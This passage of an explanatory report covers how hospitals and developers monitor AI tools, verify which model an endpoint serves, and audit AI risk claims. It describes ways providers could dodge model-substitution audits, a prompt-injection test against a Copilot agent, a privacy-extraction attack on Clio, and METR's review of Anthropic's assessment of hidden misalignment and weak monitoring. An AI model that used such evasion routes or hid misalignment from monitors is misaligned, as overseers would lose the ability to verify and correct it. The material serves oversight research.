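Sequential tests accumulate evidence from one case to the next. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For the sepsis tool, an analyst could add three points for each missed case and subtract one for each timely warning, never letting the total fall below zero. The total tends to fall by 0.2 points per case at 80 per cent sensitivity (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1) and to rise by 0.2 points per case at 70 per cent.

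With an alarm limit of 47 points, the chance of a false alarm in a year of 1,600 cases is about 5 per cent. A sudden fall to 70 per cent sets off the alarm after about 200 cases on average, or six to seven weeks. The single test needed only 109 cases, but the hospital could check the results only once.

Feng and colleagues developed a CUSUM for settings where the stream of patients and doctors' habits keep changing. The hospital sets a maximum false-alarm rate, such as 10 per cent over the whole period, and allots part of it to each check. A computer simulates many histories in which performance has not changed and sets the alarm threshold so that only the permitted share of them crosses it. The procedure raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when applied to a calculator that predicts the risk of nausea after surgery. The calculator stayed well calibrated when the researchers retrained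 it continually. In simulations with little initial data, however, the false-alarm rate exceeded the maximum.

### Language models as judges

The ground truth for a language model's answers can be hard to define. If a nurse asks the hospital's assistant what to watch for after giving a new drug, several answers may be good and others acceptable. Doctors can rate a few hundred answers, but not the thousands that the assistant gives each week, so developers often have a second language model rate them, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

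AI judges do fairly well when a clear answer exists. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as human annotators on 90 to 93 per cent of answers. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and GPT-5.4 checked 341 specific points in legal answers. Compared with the attorneys' majority verdict, GPT-5.4 had 5.6 per cent false positives and 7.0 per cent false negatives. Individual attorneys agreed with the majority on only 83.4 per cent of points, so the human standard was also uncertain.

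Raw agreement can overstate how well two raters agree, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two answers, raw agreement with people was typically around 83 per cent, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. On an even two-way choice, correcting for chance alone would turn 83 per cent agreement into a kappa of 0.66. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

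A judge can also be consistently wrong. Norman and colleagues found two models that nearly always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured an answer because of its position. This bias was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, compared with 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators can reduce it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The preference for longer answers, an older concern, had almost disappeared in all 21 models.

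The choice of human raters matters as much as the choice of judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. For a medical assistant, a report of "high agreement with humans" therefore means little unless readers know who the humans were. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that a judge from the same model family may share the assistant's weaknesses, and cites worse results in Kinyarwanda than in English.

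If the hospital knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the score. Let θ be the true share of good answers, *q*₁ the chance that the judge passes a good answer and *q*₀ the chance that it fails a bad one. The judge then passes a share *p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ), so

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If 95 per cent of answers are good, a judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7 passes 87 per cent of all answers. The formula corrects this to 95 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula, along with a way to calculate its uncertainty.

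But somebody has to measure *q*₁ and *q*₀. If doctors do this by labeling 100 good and 100 bad answers, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, even if the judge rates a million answers. If the doctors instead rated 200 random answers themselves, the margin would be about three points. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges gave more precise estimates than human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' preferences between models, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on an easier benchmark.

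A judge is more useful for detecting change, as long as its error rates stay the same. If the share of good answers falls from 95 to 90 per cent, the share the judge passes falls from 87 to 84 per cent. About 1,700 answers from each period are enough to detect this drop, and the judge can rate them in an afternoon.

The condition often fails when the developer replaces the assistant's model, because the new model's style may be harder for the judge to assess. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version produces 2 percentage points more good answers, but the judge recognises good answers from it 3 points less often, so the measured result is a loss of 0.25 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting both versions' results with the same error rates can also give a wrong answer that appears highly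 certain. Doctors therefore have to label a new sample after each change of model.

### Summaries of private conversations

A judge rates answers on criteria that someone chose beforehand. To discover unexpected uses and problems, a developer has to look at what people ask, and those conversations may contain private medical or financial details. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). One model summarises each conversation without personal details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and has a model write a title and description for each remaining group. Another model then removes descriptions that still contain private information.

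Clio reconstructed the known topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

It also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety filters. The filters wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, and flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. For such safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and can trace results to individual accounts, so the privacy protection is weaker.

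Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent. It also can't reliably measure how often problems occur. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name a problem even when there was none. The appendix adds that the published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgments of how Claude behaved. A simple classifier with a "no problem" option is a better choice for measuring a rate.

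Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to three outside research teams, which each studied about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), badly worded questions led to misleading categories, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The teams had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but these were more casual than real use of Claude.

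How well the system protects users is in dispute. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's results and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, extracted medical histories from up to 65 per cent of artificial patient chats in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack on the live system possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule it out and that only formal guarantees would be enough. Such guarantees are hard to give for written descriptions, as Tamkin and colleagues had noted, so a developer who insists on them may have to publish less detail.

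### Fairness, privacy, security and explanations

The hospital can monitor fairness by tracking sensitivity in each group, but this takes eight months for a group that makes up a tenth of patients. Staff can check other figures sooner. If blood results are missing for 30 per cent of pregnant women and 10 per cent of other patients, the tool has less information about the pregnant women, and staff can correct this before anyone has counted missed cases. They can also compare how long patients in different groups wait for a nurse after a warning. Equal waiting times and complete data do not prove that the tool is fair, because the diagnoses may still be biased.

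The access log is the most useful record for monitoring privacy. Staff can count how often someone opens the data of patients they don't treat, and ask for a reason. Staff can't tell from the log whether an outsider has inferred that a person's record was in the training data, so the developer has to repeat the simulated attack whenever it retrains the model. Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can identify people even without names, so the hospital should limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

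Signs of an attack on the tool include logins at unusual hours and temperatures that differ from those on the bedside monitor. If the tool is an agent, they also include actions that no user requested. A month without such signs may mean that nobody attacked or that an attack went unnoticed. To estimate how much tampering the security monitoring misses, staff can plant harmless false readings in test records. If it detects 17 of 20, it probably misses some real tampering too, particularly by attackers who know what it checks.

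Software can track how the recorded explanations change over time. If a fast pulse was the main reason for 40 per cent of warnings in March but only 10 per cent in June, a technician should check the pulse data first. This tracking can't show whether explanations still help nurses tell correct warnings from false ones, as they did in the test before release. New nurses have joined since then and experienced ones may have stopped reading the explanations, so the hospital has to repeat that test with the nurses now on the wards.

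## Checking which system is running and renewing assurance after changes

The hospital's assurance case covers only version 2.1 of the sepsis tool with the threshold set to 0.6. If the developer installs version 2.2 overnight, or a technician resets the threshold to 0.7, the monitoring figures keep arriving, but the assurance case no longer describes the system in use. The hospital therefore has to know which version and settings are running, decide which changes matter, and renew the evidence that those changes have undermined.

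This is harder with a language model that the hospital rents. The hospital's assistant sends questions to an endpoint, a network address where another company runs the model, and receives only text. That company can change the model or its system prompt (standing instructions that precede every question) without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts on the social network X because of rogue employees or bad updates. It also cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

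Agents have more parts that can change. An agent may gain a tool, such as one for ordering laboratory tests, while the model stays the same. If it keeps notes on past tasks, it may behave differently in June than it did when tested in March, even though nobody has installed anything. Three model versions, four system prompts and five tools that staff can switch on or off give 3 × 4 × 2⁵ = 384 configurations, not counting differences in the notes. The hospital can test only a few of these, so it needs a way to show that it is running one it has tested.

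### Records, hashes and signatures

A version record is the easiest check and the weakest. A fuller record is a component list, or "bill of materials", in which the supplier names the model version, training data, software libraries, prompts and tools, and where each came from. Software companies already keep such lists, and *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* reports that researchers have extended them to AI components that change through retraining. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, the hospital can use the list to find which of its systems contain it. But the list is only a statement by the person who wrote it, and it could be wrong because a busy administrator forgot to update it or a dishonest supplier falsified it.

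A hash links the record to a specific file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. The developer publishes the hash of the version it tested. The hospital computes the hash of the file on its own server, which takes seconds for a small model, and compares the two. It should check the settings file the same way, because changing the threshold there doesn't change the model's hash.

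The developer can also vouch for the file's origin with a digital signature. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file. But the key may have been stolen, and the signature doesn't show that the approval was justified.

Hashes and signatures work well for checking a tool that the hospital runs itself, though the program in memory can still differ from the file on disk. They do little to verify a rented model, since the company can send the correct hash and then use a different model to answer.

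### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Attestation closes much of that gap. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software starts there, the chip hashes what it loads and signs the result with a key built in by the manufacturer. The hospital compares these hashes with those of the model it tested. It also sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that the company can't reuse an old report. The encrypted connection has to end inside the sealed area, because otherwise the company could present a report from one machine and answer from another.

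This protection slows a model only modestly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. With 64 requests at once, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 3 per cent, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15 per cent. Few users would notice either slowdown, and a company handling many requests at once would lose little capacity.

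There are four main obstacles. First, customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company that runs the model, so a design flaw or a leaked key could let someone forge reports. Second, Cai and colleagues point out that outsiders can't interpret a hash unless they can find out which software and model it stands for. They call for open-source serving software and a trusted way to distribute the hashes. Third, the company has to be willing to offer all this. Fourth, a report about the model's server doesn't cover the databases, web pages and tools that an agent uses on other machines.

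A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's parameters. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that the committed model produced this output from this input, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the parameters. This is the strongest evidence of identity available, because it covers each individual answer and relies on cryptography rather than trusted hardware.

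It has also been far too slow for everyday use. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 method that could handle a language model with 13 billion parameters but took several minutes per proof. The sepsis model is much smaller, but with 500 patients and a score for each every 15 minutes, the hospital would need 48,000 proofs a day. Even at one minute each, those proofs would keep 34 machines busy around the clock.

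These methods help the hospital check which system it is running, not whether the system works. The first version of the sepsis tool, whose warnings mostly came too late, could have had a complete component list, a matching hash, a valid signature, a clean attestation and a proof for every score. Proof of identity only lets the hospital carry over the evidence it already has, however poor that evidence is.

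### Comparing answers from outside

When a company offers no attestation, its customers can only study the answers to work out which model is running. Looking for an exact match with a known copy of the model doesn't work. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely next token, and across 100 questions the answers from commercial services never fully matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines. They attribute this to small numerical differences between hardware and software. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable, because a system prompt can tell it to give another.

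Gao and colleagues turned the problem into a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the endpoint, and tests whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Let *x* and *x′* be answers from the trusted copy, *y* and *y′* answers from the endpoint, and *k* the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. The auditor estimates

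E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

If the two sources are the same, answers match as often between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy share 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint share 14, and a pair with one answer from each shares 9. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random sets many times and counts how often the result is 8 or more.

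In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against altered models. The alterations included quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints served something different from the models Meta had published. Perplexity failed every test, and one of its endpoints differed from the published model about as much as a different model would. Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company learned of the work only on publication.

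A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not whether they are worse. On a set of programming tasks, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The test also relies on the company not trying to hide a substitution. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the original model's answers with answers from a quantised model, the test raised an alarm no more often than it would by chance. A dishonest company could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model.

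Honest companies also make substitutes harder to detect, because they choose different settings and rarely document them. For example, one may make a model's word choices more varied, while another may penalise repetition. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies found that once they allowed for such legitimate differences, neither the test by Gao and colleagues nor a later one, the rank-based uniformity test, could detect an endpoint that answered 10 per cent of 200 requests with a substitute. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the later test compares one answer from the endpoint with about 100 from a local copy. Both tests check whether answers fit the model's overall distribution, so neither can show where a particular answer came from.

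The company's own method first scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are, until the scores centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate differences, which mainly shift the scores of the whole batch, but a substitute model's answers remain individually surprising. The auditor counts the answers that are still surprising and compares the count with what legitimate settings can produce.

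The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. With 10 per cent of 200 requests replaced, it raised an alarm at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 US cents in fees. But it never detected the swap in one setting with an older release of the same model and ordinary user requests, even with 400 requests. It also needs a local copy of the advertised model, so it can't check models whose parameters are secret.

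Whether an alarm is false can depend on what the customer cares about. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78 per cent of the time, a small change in temperature 8 per cent of the time, and a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort on the same model 61 per cent of the time. An auditor looking for fraud would call the reasoning-effort flags false alarms, but a hospital that tested its assistant at high effort would want to know if the effort setting had changed.

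Customers who use a secret model can compare a reseller with the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer does not sell it. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers they tested. Of 24 endpoints at these resellers, 11 failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", its characteristic way of answering chosen questions. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence, and that an endpoint that passes this month may serve a different model next month.

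### Watching for silent changes

With the official service, the customer can at least compare the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues does this with log probabilities, the scores a model gives each possible next token. About a quarter of the endpoints on one large marketplace return them. The monitor sends the single letter "x" every hour, requests one token, and tests whether the average scores have changed. At GPT-4.1 prices, this costs 14 cents a year.

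Over more than four months, the monitor tracked 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Almost all involved models with public parameters, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The monitor found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the two companies that answered questions about the changes declined to give details. The researchers note that regulators assess a system once and then assume that the endpoint keeps serving the same model.

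Endpoints that return only text need a different method. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two next tokens. Even at the lowest temperature, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to its parameters makes it output only one of them. They proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity of these prompts to such changes grows without limit, while that of ordinary prompts vanishes. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them, at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable tests.

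Like the hospital's weekly tests of the sepsis tool, repeated checks also need protection against accumulating false alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a sequential test that lets the monitor stop at any time without inflating the error rate. The hospital could run a small check of this kind every day. If it raised an alarm, staff would rerun their own few hundred questions about drugs and doses, because only those show whether the change matters to nurses.

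### Which changes call for a new assessment

Retesting everything after every change would be safe but would discourage repairs, so regulators distinguish between kinds of change. Both the EU and the US reward developers who describe future changes in advance.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the law's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification" (Article 43). Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the developer's legal duties (Article 25).

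The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a developer to get new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device, and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a change follows the plan, the developer doesn't need to make a new submission.

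Suppose both authorities regulate the sepsis tool as a medical device, and the developer's documents foresee retraining twice a year on newer records with the same inputs. The rules would then probably apply like this:

| Change | EU AI Act | US change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model as planned | Not substantial | Covered, if the new version passes the plan's tests |
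| The developer adds nurses' written notes as an input, which nobody planned | Substantial if it affects compliance, for example with the accuracy requirement | Not covered; the developer checks whether the change needs clearance |
| The hospital uses the tool on children | Substantial, and the hospital takes on the developer's duties | Not covered; marketing the tool for children would need clearance |
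| The hospital lowers the threshold within the range that the instructions allow | Not substantial | Part of the device as cleared |

A plan's value depends on its acceptance tests. Suppose the protocol requires that a new version be tested on at least 500 new sepsis cases, that the 95 per cent interval for its rate of timely warnings lie wholly above 80 per cent, and that the rate be at least 70 per cent on every ward. The developer retrains the system with records from the new cancer ward, and the resulting version 2.2 warns in time in 430 of 500 cases. The interval runs from about 83 to 89 per cent, so version 2.2 meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because it warns in time in only 24 of 40 cases, or 60 per cent, on the cancer ward.

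Under the plan, the developer may not release version 2.2, even though it is an improvement. The hospital keeps version 2.1, which caught only 10 of 40 cases on the same ward. The plan could instead have required that a new version do no worse on any ward than the current one, with the 70 per cent as a condition for using the tool on that ward at all. The developer has to consider this when it writes the plan.

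Neither system fits a rented language model well. The company that builds the hospital's assistant can plan its own changes, but not those of the company that supplies the model. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the assistant's developer may be responsible for a modification it didn't make and doesn't know about. The developer can ask for a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes, and use the outside tests to check that the supplier complies. In both jurisdictions the developer is also the first to judge how important a change is, and it saves time and money if it decides the change is minor.

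### Assurance cases that change with the system

A new version rarely invalidates a whole assurance case. If version 2.2 differs from 2.1 only in the model's parameters, the hospital needs new evidence on reliability, fairness and explanations, and also on privacy because new patients' records were used in training. The timing of the alert for lost data and the controls on staff logins depend on other software, so the hospital can keep the existing evidence on them once someone has confirmed that this software is unchanged. A *dynamic* assurance case records these dependencies so that a change or a live measurement automatically marks the affected claims as open.

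Little of this is automated today. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that engineers maintain safety cases mostly by hand, at great cost and with many errors. Existing methods for tracing the effects of a change also tend to overestimate them, which reopens claims that are still sound.

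Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a process with three phases, for design, operation and later changes. They built part of the first phase and tried it on a simulated robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one limit and stops when it passes a second. Engineers list properties the robot must have, such as "critical radiation always triggers the emergency mode". A program called PRISM then checks these properties in every situation that a mathematical model of the robot allows, and calculates probabilities such as the chance of completing the patrol. Whenever an engineer saves changes to the list, a plug-in reruns PRISM and redraws the matching part of the assurance argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation.

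This removes copying errors and keeps the diagram up to date with the calculations. The other two phases exist only as a design. In operation, monitors would reopen a claim when confidence in it fell below a limit such as 95 per cent. After a change, each claim would count as valid, invalid or uncertain, and engineers would start with those that were critical to safety or easy to renew. For now, people insert the markers for all this and link the results of a second verification program by hand.

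The approach suits rules better than learned models. For the sepsis tool, PRISM could check the logic that raises an alert when data stop arriving, because an engineer can write that logic down in full. Nobody can do that for the combinations of pulse and temperature that mean sepsis, and Abeywickrama and colleagues leave learned components for future work. A proof also covers only the model of the robot, not the robot itself. If the radiation sensor sticks at a low reading, the emergency mode never starts, even though the property holds in every situation the program examined.

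### Trustworthy AI Posture

*Trustworthy AI Posture* takes its approach from cybersecurity, where companies monitor a constantly updated "posture" instead of waiting for a yearly audit. Guy Lupo, Bao Quoc Vo and Natania Locke designed it for organisations with too many short-lived agents for human auditors to examine individually. The method splits a claim into objectives, risks and tests. Each test reports successes and failures, which the software combines into a weighted score at every level. It then converts the top score to green, amber or red.

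One paper compared thirteen existing frameworks for AI audit and assurance to show a gap in them. It rated each from 0 to 5 on governance, operations (how it collects evidence) and audit (how it turns evidence into a verdict). None of the thirteen reached level 4, which meant ready for continuous assurance, in all three. The paper gave NIST's AI RMF 2 for governance, 1 for operations and 0 for audit, and gave its own framework 4 in each.

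Lupo, Vo and Locke designed the benchmark themselves and acknowledge that it might favour their framework. To guard against this, they set strict rules that give a framework credit only for supplying a usable template or procedure, not for recommending one. These rules make the scoring less arbitrary but leave a deeper bias, because level 4 for audit requires a formula that merges results into a continuous signal, which is what they had built. NIST's score of 0 shows only that the AI RMF is not an automated audit method, and NIST never claimed that it was.

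Their worked example concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in office software, at a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff. The board claims that Copilot and a custom agent protect data and resist attack. Four tests of data protection give a combined score of 85 per cent. Three tests of how the system handles users and attackers give 77 per cent, below the required 80, mainly because an automated attack tool planted instructions in three of ten attempts. The data protection score has a weight of 0.6 and the other score 0.4, so the total is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.818. This is above the board's threshold of 80 per cent, and the verdict is "Green with Exceptions".

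Because the total is an average, good results on one branch offset bad ones on the other. With the other results unchanged, the total would have stayed above 80 per cent even if 39 of every 100 attacks had succeeded. Ten attempts are also very few, so the 95 per cent interval for the share of attacks that the agent resists is wide, from about 40 to 89 per cent. Lupo, Vo and Locke reply that the failed branch remains visible and triggers a compulsory repair. This helps only if the people who see the green light also read the exceptions. Oddly, their benchmark did not let a framework's strength in one area offset weakness in another. A hospital that adopted the method could apply the same rule to its own systems, so that any failed branch would turn the whole claim red.

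As its designers state, the framework also combines whatever the testing tools report without checking whether those tools work. If the attack tool repeats the same list of attacks every month, the score can rise even though a new kind of attack succeeds every time.

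## Outside reviewers, legal duties and incident reports

The developer wants to sell the sepsis tool, and the hospital has already paid for it. Both therefore have reasons to interpret their own evidence favorably, even when a monitoring dashboard shows no problems. Patients, insurers and regulators want someone independent to review the tool, and they want to be told when it harms someone.

### From self-assessment to accreditation

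People use the word "audit" for several kinds of check, which differ in who carries them out and who relies on the result.

| Check | Who does it for the sepsis tool | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's staff | Whether the tool meets its requirements, with full access to model and data | The staff answer to managers who want to sell the tool |
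| Customer audit | The hospital, or a firm it hires | Whether the tool suits this hospital | The contract limits what the hospital may see |
| Independent audit | A firm that neither sells nor uses the tool | Whether particular claims are true | The developer usually chooses and pays the firm |
| Certification | A certification body | Whether an organisation or product meets a published standard | The standard may be undemanding |
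| Accreditation | A national accreditation body | Whether the certification body is competent and impartial | It does not cover the tool itself |

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a recruitment program can usually carry out the conformity assessment itself, by checking its own quality management and documentation against the law. A medical device in a higher risk class needs assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The sepsis tool would almost certainly need one, because its warnings guide urgent treatment. A buyer who reads that a product "conforms to the AI Act" should therefore find out whether anyone outside the company examined it.

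### Certifying the management or assessing the system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI. It applies to both developers and deployers. To be certified, an organisation needs an AI policy, named roles, procedures for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way to correct faults. An auditor reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

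Suppose the hospital's procedure requires a doctor to review a sample of missed sepsis cases each quarter. The auditor asks for the last four reviews, receives three and records a fault. She does not check whether the tool catches 80 per cent of cases. If the hospital had done all four reviews, found that the tool caught only 60 per cent and started a correction procedure, it could have kept its certificate. The developer could also have held a certificate while selling the flawed first version of the tool.

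Assessing the tool itself requires running a specified version at a specified threshold on real cases. The findings may not apply to the next version, even though the developer's management certificate remains valid.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements on AI expertise and audit time to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent. A hospital that receives a 42001 certificate from a supplier should check that the certifier has this accreditation and that the certificate's scope includes the team that builds the sepsis tool, since it might cover only the company's billing software.

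### The case for certifying results

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent certificate based on what a system does for people in real use. It starts from George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a good sepsis tool is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs the developer $60,000, while a bad one is worth nothing and costs $20,000. If half the tools are bad and hospitals cannot tell which, they will pay at most $50,000, the average value of a tool. At that price, developers of good tools lose money and leave the market, while developers of bad tools stay.

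Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that voluntary disclosure does not solve this, because competitors and lawyers can use what a developer documents about a product's weaknesses, which gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. Investors cannot be relied on either. In a survey the paper cites, 73 per cent of 56 venture-capital practitioners expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Internal safety teams are a weak signal too, since a company can dissolve them, as Meta did with its Responsible AI team.

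The proposed certificate would combine a minimum standard of governance with independently verified evidence of benefit, in a form that buyers recognise. For the sepsis tool, the certifier would check whether patients do better, not just whether warnings arrive in time. Patients care about that outcome, but measuring it is expensive. If 15 per cent of sepsis patients die and the tool lowers this to 13 per cent, a randomised trial needs about 9,500 sepsis patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and this hospital sees 1,600 a year. Hospitals could pool their patients, or the certifier could accept faster treatment as a substitute for survival, which brings back the problem of proxies.

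A certificate also helps only if the certifier is strict. Suppose there are 100 tools on the market, 40 of them bad. A careful certifier passes 57 of the 60 good tools and 4 of the bad ones, so about 7 per cent of the tools it certifies are bad. A careless certifier passes the same 57 good tools but 20 bad ones, so about 26 per cent of the tools it certifies are bad. The practical argument for accreditation is that the two certificates may look alike to a hospital, and developers of bad tools have a strong incentive to choose the careless certifier.

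### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No certificate exists to show that a leading AI model will not cause a catastrophe. Outside reviewers mostly examine the developer's own argument for that claim. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 15, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in the company's February report. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

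Anthropic supports the rating with eight numbered claims, much like the subclaims of an assurance case. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that undetected, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The seventh claim, that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, serves the same purpose as the hospital's side claim that its requirements cover everything that matters. Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if undetected misalignment is pervasive. Its argument about this worst case therefore depends heavily on pervasive, undetected misalignment being very unlikely.

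Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but did not change any conclusions.

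The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that safeguards or alignment training would have stopped one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

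In the language of assurance cases, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the top claim but little of the support for it. This matters for the next model because, if today's models are safe only for lack of certain abilities, that reason disappears once a model acquires them, whereas evidence that a safeguard works might carry over. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this part of the review, which is the most useful. The point about monitoring also shows the value of access, because a reviewer with only the public version would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

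In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR had much more access this time, as Anthropic shared the private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

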